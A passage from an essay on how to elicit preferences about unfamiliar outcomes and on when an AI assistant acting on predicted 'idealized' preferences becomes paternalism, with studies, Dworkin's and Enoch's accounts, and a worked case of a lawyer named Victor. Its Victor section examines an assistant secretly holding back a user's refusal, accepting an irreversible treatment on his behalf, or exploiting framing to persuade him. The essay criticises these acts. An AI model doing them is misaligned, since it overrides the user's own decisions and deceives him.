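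For paid work, the obvious quantity to use in the reversal test is hours. A voter who opposes both a 20-hour week and a 60-hour week should be able to explain why 40 is best. But moving from 20 hours to none may remove something that moving from 40 to 20 does not, such as workers' bargaining power. The test also works badly for changes without a scale. For example, a mind that can't feel boredom has no obvious opposite. The closest might be a mind that feels bored more often, but few people would choose that either.

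Even a voter who fails the test may have a legitimate reason to keep what they have. People rightly value their own children above equally charming strangers, and someone may value a trade they have practised for thirty years in the same way. But the test can show that this voter's "no" is weak evidence about which life would be better for people who have no such trade to lose.

### Showing an AI instead of telling it

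Since people's descriptions of what they want are unreliable, some economists would have AI systems learn from choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods directly. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices, and Ellis and Huang checked how many of these a language model could predict from each kind of information:

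| Information the model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI's description of the person, based on the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Just two choices predicted about as well as the written instructions, if they came from the difficult lotteries or from ones that often make people inconsistent. Two easy choices did worse, because nearly everyone makes them the same way. Choices seem to have an advantage over written instructions mostly because people struggle to put their preferences into words, since the AI's descriptions did almost as well as the choices. People wrote much shorter instructions than the AI did, and they wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while the AI wrote about "expected value".

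The gains are modest. Without any information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time, so the instructions added 6 points and the choices 9. The comparison also favours choices, because the later test used choices between very similar lotteries. If participants had later named prices instead, their earlier choices might have predicted less, as the results from the casino gamblers suggest.

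Participants were also poor judges of which method represented them better. Excluding ties, 56% chose the more accurate model to make their decisions, which is not significantly better than chance. This weakens the common safeguard of showing people a system's account of what they want and asking them to approve it.

The larger difficulty with unfamiliar outcomes is the lack of real choices to observe. A developer could ask people to choose between imaginary lives, but the AI would then be learning from answers to hypothetical questions, which it was supposed to avoid. Real choices about related things might still help. Someone who has twice turned down promotion to spend more time at home has shown something about how they value work. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where what people say conflicts with what they choose, since it may be unclear which represents them. AI models already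 differ in which they follow. When the instructions and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

### Interviews run by language models

A language model can also interview people, which combines the scale of a poll with the follow-up questions of a conversation. Anthropic used this method to study what 81,000 people want from AI.

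Follow-up questions are valuable because first answers are often vague. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter asked for, at 49%, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call such answers "top of mind". An interviewer could ask each person what they meant, and could ask someone who rejects a world of abundance whether they think it would be bad or just don't believe it would happen.

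But every follow-up question could also give someone a preference they didn't have before. An interviewer that begins with "What would you miss most about work?" does roughly what the professor did when he asked students whether he would have to pay them. Short conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, so the interviewer's influence might remain when a researcher calls back to check.

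Sorting the answers also introduces errors. When two people independently sorted a sample of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's answers by the values they expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model agreed with one of them slightly better, at 0.55 on the same sample. These results reasonably support letting a model do the sorting, but they give little reason to trust any summary of 80,000 interviews to within a few percentage points.

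Researchers could measure the interviewer's influence by randomly assigning people to different models and opening questions. If opposition to the plan ends up 20 points higher among people first asked what they would miss about work than among people first asked what they would do with their time, the interviews created much of the preference that researchers recorded.

### A checklist for trustworthy elicitation

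A government that wants to know whether voters have a real preference about ending paid work could do the following:

1. **Randomize the first question.** Half the sample first considers what income would make up for losing their job, and half considers what they would pay to be free of it. The main question is then the same for everyone.
2. **Reverse the starting point.** Half decide whether to end paid work. The other half imagine a country that has never had it, and decide whether to introduce it.
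3. **Ask for choices as well as prices.** Agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone.
4. **Separate disbelief from dislike.** People first say how likely they think it is that the plan could work as described. They then assume that it does, answer a question or two to show they have understood this, and only then say whether they want it.
5. **Offer "I cannot say" as well as "both are equally good".** Someone who finds the two lives equally good should choose the plan once it comes with an extra $1,000 a year. Someone who has no idea how to compare them will probably still have no idea.
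6. **Repeat the question weeks later, in different words.** The delay makes it harder for people to remember and copy their first answer.

Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that someone had a preference before being asked. Ariely and colleagues think people use their earlier choices as precedents, so a voter whose first answer was arbitrary may repeat it for years. Randomizing the first question helps test for this. If the question people get first has no lasting effect on their answers, their consistency probably comes from something other than the questionnaire.

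Stable totals aren't enough either. Suppose 60% say yes in every version of the poll. Perhaps 60% of people firmly want the plan. Or perhaps nobody has a view and everyone has a 60% chance of saying yes on any given day. In the second case, people would give the same answer twice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If *f* is the share of people with a firm answer, and the rest answer at random with the same 60% chance of a yes, the share who repeat their answer should be

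*f* + 0.52(1 − *f*)

If 88% of people repeat their answer, *f* is 0.75, so about three quarters have a firm preference. If 60% repeat it, *f* is about 0.17.

Strong evidence that a preference exists would be that most people give the same answer in both directions, whichever question they saw first, and give it again a month later. Their answers should also depend on things that matter, such as the size of the guaranteed income, and not on the digits of a social security number. The evidence would be stronger still if these answers predicted who chose to join a trial. A government would then know what people wanted, although they could still be wrong about how they would feel.

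With 400 people in each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. If 70% of those who started with paid work wanted to keep it, and only 35% of those who started without it wanted to introduce it, the government should report that at least a third of the people polled seem to prefer whichever arrangement they start with. It should not average the two results and announce that the country is evenly split.

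## When acting on idealized preferences becomes paternalism

Even a careful poll will record some answers that rest on a mistake. An AI system could set those answers aside and act on people's idealized preferences instead. Its developer could say that this serves people better than acting on their stated answers, but the people affected could reply that nobody asked whether they wanted this.

### What counts as paternalism

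Gerald Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* has three conditions. One party treats another paternalistically by doing something, or failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the person has not consented, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

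The second condition covers people who don't know what is happening as well as people who object. The third mentions the person's own values, so a system that secretly did exactly what a user would have wanted could still be acting paternalistically. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interference that is indifferent to what the person values. Under that definition, a company that got users to tick a box for "all beneficial treatments" might be acting paternalistically if it then ignored what each user cared about.

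Dworkin uses an example from John Stuart Mill to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A man is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

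Paternalists also differ over whether they may correct people's goals. A weak paternalist interferes only when someone has chosen a bad way to get what they want. If a man climbs out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist will pull him back. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist will stop him.

Acting on idealized preferences can mean correcting a person's goals, although it looks like the mildest combination, soft and weak paternalism. When Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond, a friend who hands him box B, where the diamond actually is, corrects only his means. But a system that acts on its prediction that a man would want a calmer character if he understood what calm people enjoy would be correcting one of his goals, even though his mistake may sound like a factual one.

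### A refusal that the assistant expects to be a mistake

Victor is a lawyer with a quick temper who loves to win. A clinic offers him a safe but irreversible treatment that would make him calmer and less competitive. Victor tells the AI assistant that handles his correspondence to turn the offer down, mentioning that he can't risk losing his memory. The treatment doesn't affect memory. Based on years of his messages, the assistant estimates a 90% chance that he would accept if he were properly informed.

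The assistant can start by telling Victor that his memory is not at risk. This doesn't interfere with his choice. Keeping quiet would be closer to paternalism, since Dworkin lists withholding information someone has a right to as a clear case of interference. Victor may still tell the assistant to drop the subject, and if it sends him a fourth article about the treatment that week, it is pestering him.

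The assistant could also advise Victor by telling him that it expects he would accept, and why. Akhlaghi would object if Victor hadn't asked for advice. The wording of the advice matters too, since more patients choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. If developers judge a system only by results, it could learn to exploit this. Kazeev and Phan, whose floor forbids lying for a user's own good, call the temptation to do so the "paternalism loophole" and regard it as the mirror image of flattery. They would let the assistant choose what to emphasize and when to bring it up, as an honest clinician does.

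Delay is harder to judge. Suppose the clinic is holding a place for Victor until Friday, and if he gives it up he will have to wait a year for another. On Monday, the assistant could hold back the refusal and ask whether he still wants to send it now that he knows about his memory. This resembles stopping the man at the bridge, and it barely inconveniences Victor. If he says yes, the assistant should send the refusal. It begins to interfere if it keeps asking until Thursday in the hope of a better answer, or if it holds the refusal back without telling him and lets him wrongly believe he has turned the clinic down.

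Accepting on Victor's behalf would meet all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, however accurate the prediction. If the assistant accepted because a calmer Victor would be a better man, Dworkin would call it moral paternalism. If it accepted in order to spare Victor's colleagues, that would not be paternalism, but Victor would have just as much reason to complain.

A simple calculation shows how little the prediction adds when Victor is there to answer. Let *b* be the benefit if he is someone who would accept when informed, *h* the harm of treating him if he is not, and *c* the cost of asking him again. If we assume that he understands the information and answers accordingly, the expected values are:

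- Accept without asking: 0.9*b* − 0.1*h*
- Inform him and ask: 0.9*b* − *c*

Asking is better whenever *c* is less than 0.1*h*. Here *c* is a minute of Victor's time and *h* is a permanent change of character that he never wanted. If the assistant accepted for 10,000 users like him, it would permanently change about 1,000 people who would have refused even with the facts. A confident prediction is a good reason to ask Victor again rather than accept for him.

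### Why his later agreement would prove little

People who interfere often say that the other person will soon agree with them. The man at the bridge will probably agree once an interpreter arrives. He already wanted not to drown, so he can thank his rescuer without any change in what he wants.

Victor can't confirm the prediction in the same way. If what he is missing can be put into words, the assistant can tell him and let him decide. If it can't, because nobody can know what such calm is like without having it, the assistant is relying on something Victor can't check. The assistant has no good reason to decide for him in either case.

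His agreement after the treatment would be no better evidence than the contentment of Paul's vampires, because a treatment that makes people calmer will presumably also make them less angry about being treated without permission.

Some paternalists argue that interfering with a choice now can protect a person's freedom later. Dworkin's examples are Mill's view that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery and the similar case for keeping them from drugs that destroy the mind. This argument could support stopping someone from recklessly accepting an irreversible treatment. It doesn't support overriding Victor's refusal, because he can still change his mind, even if he has to wait a year for another place.

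### When hypothetical consent counts

Doctors sometimes give blood to an unconscious patient because she would agree if she were awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, examines how such hypothetical consent could make any moral difference, given two common objections.

One objection to relying on imagined consent is that permission has no effect unless someone actually gives it, just as a thirsty man gets no relief from water that would have been there if things had been different. The other objection is that the patient's imagined consent is redundant. She would agree to treatment because she wants to go on living, so the doctors could treat her for that reason alone.

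Enoch replies to the second objection that it may not matter why the patient would consent. She might agree out of fear of death, love for her children or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her in all of these cases, it is because she would consent in each of them.

Enoch describes two more unconscious patients who need blood, both of whom would refuse it if they were awake. One is a man terrified of needles, and the other is a woman whose Christian Science faith forbids the transfusion. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling, even if she would be perfectly happy about it afterwards. The man may wish to be rid of his fear, whereas the woman's faith is part of who she is.

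Enoch concludes that people value autonomy for two reasons. They want to live by their own deepest commitments (nonalienation), and they want the last word on matters that are theirs to decide (sovereignty). Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. Enoch imagines a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but what he eats is his decision. Once he insists, it doesn't matter what he would have decided in another frame of mind.

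Victor is awake and has answered, so on Enoch's account the prediction can't replace his permission. The assistant could still learn something about his commitments from it. If Victor has spent years trying to control his temper, that temper may be like the fear of needles, and the treatment would bring him closer to the man he wants to be. If he regards his fighting spirit as the core of who he is, it is more like the Christian Scientist's faith. The assistant can ask Victor which is true, but it shouldn't answer for him. Even if he were in a coma, the treatment could wait until he woke up.

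The two concerns can also conflict within one person. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who, facing death, loses his nerve and asks for a blood transfusion. He thinks doctors clearly should give it to him. Enoch is unsure what they should do if the man is unconscious but would have lost his nerve and asked for blood had he been awake. Neither a person's commitments nor their predicted answer seems to settle every case.

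Enoch thinks sovereignty matters especially in politics. A dictatorship whose policies happened to fit everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. Suppose a government cancelled the referendum on paid work because an AI system had calculated that informed voters would vote yes. Even if the calculation were correct, the voters would have lost their say. Enoch calls it "entirely ludicrous" to think that such a policy leaves people's liberty intact.

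### The dispute over nudging

Most of AI assistants' influence will be subtler than persuading someone to accept a treatment. An assistant has to list one option first, and many people will take it. Thaler and Sunstein made a similar point about cafeterias. Somebody has to decide where the food goes, and the arrangement affects what people eat, so the manager might as well choose one that leaves customers better off in their own judgment.

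Sunstein accepts that this is paternalism, but calls it paternalism about means and compares it to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination and the device finds a better route. Many people seem to know they need such help. In a small online survey Sunstein ran, 70% of about 200 people said they had some problem with self-control.

A navigation device needs a destination, however, and people may not have settled preferences that could serve as one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover the "purified" preferences underneath. It argues that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment it describes, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at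 a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. The gap is hard to defend as rational, but the experiment does not show whether the owners valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

Infante and colleagues then imagine a customer who takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. They give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But if these facts don't settle which is better for him, he can still take whatever is in front without making any error of reasoning, and he has no hidden preference for the manager to discover.

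*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that economists can purify preferences without assuming an inner agent, by relying on what it calls structural rationality, usually understood as how well a person's attitudes fit together. This may rescue the idea of purified preferences, but it doesn't obviously help economists find them. For example, a student who puts two different prices on the same mug could become consistent by changing either one.

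Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, accepts the criticism and proposes a different standard. Hausman describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. The second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, whether or not her "true" self was against it. Officials can't know what is best for her, but they know that fruit is healthier than mousse and that health is good for most people. Hausman thinks such rules of thumb are a questionable basis for coercion but good enough to justify putting the fruit at the front.

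This is the most sensible position for cafeterias, but it helps little with unfamiliar outcomes. Nobody has a reliable rule of thumb about whether people should be less competitive or live to 150, so a developer who made "accept" the default would be relying on their own opinion. Hausman's nudges are also low-risk because they are easy to resist, and a customer who regrets choosing fruit can have cake the next day. A default that led to an irreversible treatment would be riskier. The assistant would do better to give Victor no default and wait for him to choose.

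### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Hospitals already act on predictions of what people would want. When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this practice, called substituted judgment, into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors should follow that decision.

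Relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the person who would decide for each patient tried to guess the answer. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. People whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and lists a 1994 study in which discussion did help.

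Even these figures can flatter relatives. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs and four imaginary strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, relatives guessed correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of relatives said they would, so the two would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

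(0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Someone who knew nothing about the patients and guessed "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5% of cases, slightly more often than the relatives.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule of that kind. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than most, since relatives' average accuracy is only 68%.

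Later proposals use more information. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the formal version that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014, which would survey many people and predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor built on a language model and trained on the patient's own data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that other researchers have since built a related prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Relatives are about as accurate, and they find such decisions very stressful.

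*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that predicting a patient's preferences from age or race threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision should reflect their own values. A personalized predictor partly avoids this problem, but Starke and Jox doubt that it could apply the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences the way someone who knows their story can. Earp and colleagues reply that whether it could do so depends on what one means by understanding, and that not every preference comes from reasoning.

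Checking whether a prediction was right is a harder problem. If the patient dies, nobody can ask them. Earp and colleagues admit that even if the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them too much for their answer to show what they would have said before. Victor's assistant would have the same problem, and the whole purpose of Victor's treatment would be to change him.

Relatives don't always want the most accurate answer. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, but a common view was that relatives should decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests. They may not be unusual, since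 *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of those deciding for a patient focused more on well-being than on the patient's preferences.

None of this supports overriding Victor. Doctors turn to relatives and predictors because the patient can't speak, which makes *c* impossibly high in the earlier calculation. The studies also measure accuracy against what healthy people say they would want in imaginary situations. A predictor that scored 100% would therefore perfectly predict what people say they want, and Victor has already said what he wants.

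### What AI developers' rules say

AI companies have published rules that bear on Victor's case. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should respect "people's autonomy and their right to make decisions within their own purview" and care about their "long-term well-being". If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec let an assistant push back on a request that goes against the user's best interests, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions".

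Under either document, an assistant could correct Victor about his memory and would then have to send his refusal. Anthropic's constitution also uses a kind of hypothetical consent, but only to restrain Claude, which should not take high-stakes actions on its own if the people it works for have prohibited them or would do so if asked. Predicted approval doesn't entitle Claude to ignore an instruction. This asymmetry is sensible for irreversible acts, but it doesn't settle what "long-term well-being" means when a treatment would change the person whose well-being is at stake.

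### Tests for telling help from paternalism

Victor's case suggests several tests for a system that wants to act on an idealized preference, though every one of them has opponents.

One test is whether the person can see the inference. "You would probably accept, because you have apologized to four colleagues this month" gives Victor something to dispute. "People like you usually accept" gives him much less. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) makes a related case for recommendation algorithms that users can understand and control, since opaque ones may give people false ideas about who they are. In one study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default was just as effective when people knew about it, although some supporters of nudging may worry that an explained nudge will stop working. Yudkowsky would reject this test for a superintelligence, because the system might act on wishes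 that nobody today could follow.

One test is whether the person can refuse. Being able to refuse protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, and Victor's assistant fails the test if it accepts for him or secretly withholds his answer. Hard paternalists would reject the test, since they think some choices are bad enough to override. Soft paternalists would accept it only for someone who is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts, so they would not apply it to a man who refuses while delirious.

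It matters whether the person can reverse the act. If an assistant raises Victor's pension contributions by 1% and tells him, he can undo the change in a minute, but he can't undo the treatment if an assistant accepts it. Akhlaghi would say that reversible interference is still interference. Bostrom would probably object from the other side, since waiting can also be irreversible for the very old.

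One test is whether the person would agree beforehand, based on what they already care about. The man at the bridge and Fred would. Victor might, if he is worried only about his memory, and in that case he can say so himself. Pettigrew would reject this test because it gives later selves no say.

One test for paternalism is whether the system would have questioned the opposite answer. If the assistant questions Victor's "no" because of a factual mistake, it should also question a "yes" that rests on an equally serious mistake. Many doctors would reject equal treatment because medical practice sets a lower standard for refusing treatment than for accepting it. They would presumably accept a system that questioned only acceptances. The greater concern is a system that questions only refusals, which a clinic with treatments to sell would prefer.

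A system could pass most of these tests and still wear Victor down by asking him every morning. He could prevent this by setting the terms himself. If he tells the assistant to hold any medical refusal for 48 hours and check with him once, the delay is no longer paternalistic, because he has consented to it. He should be much more hesitant to let the assistant accept irreversible treatments whenever it is 90% sure, because he would be agreeing in advance to changes that neither of them can yet describe. After the first change, a different man would be deciding whether to renew the permission.
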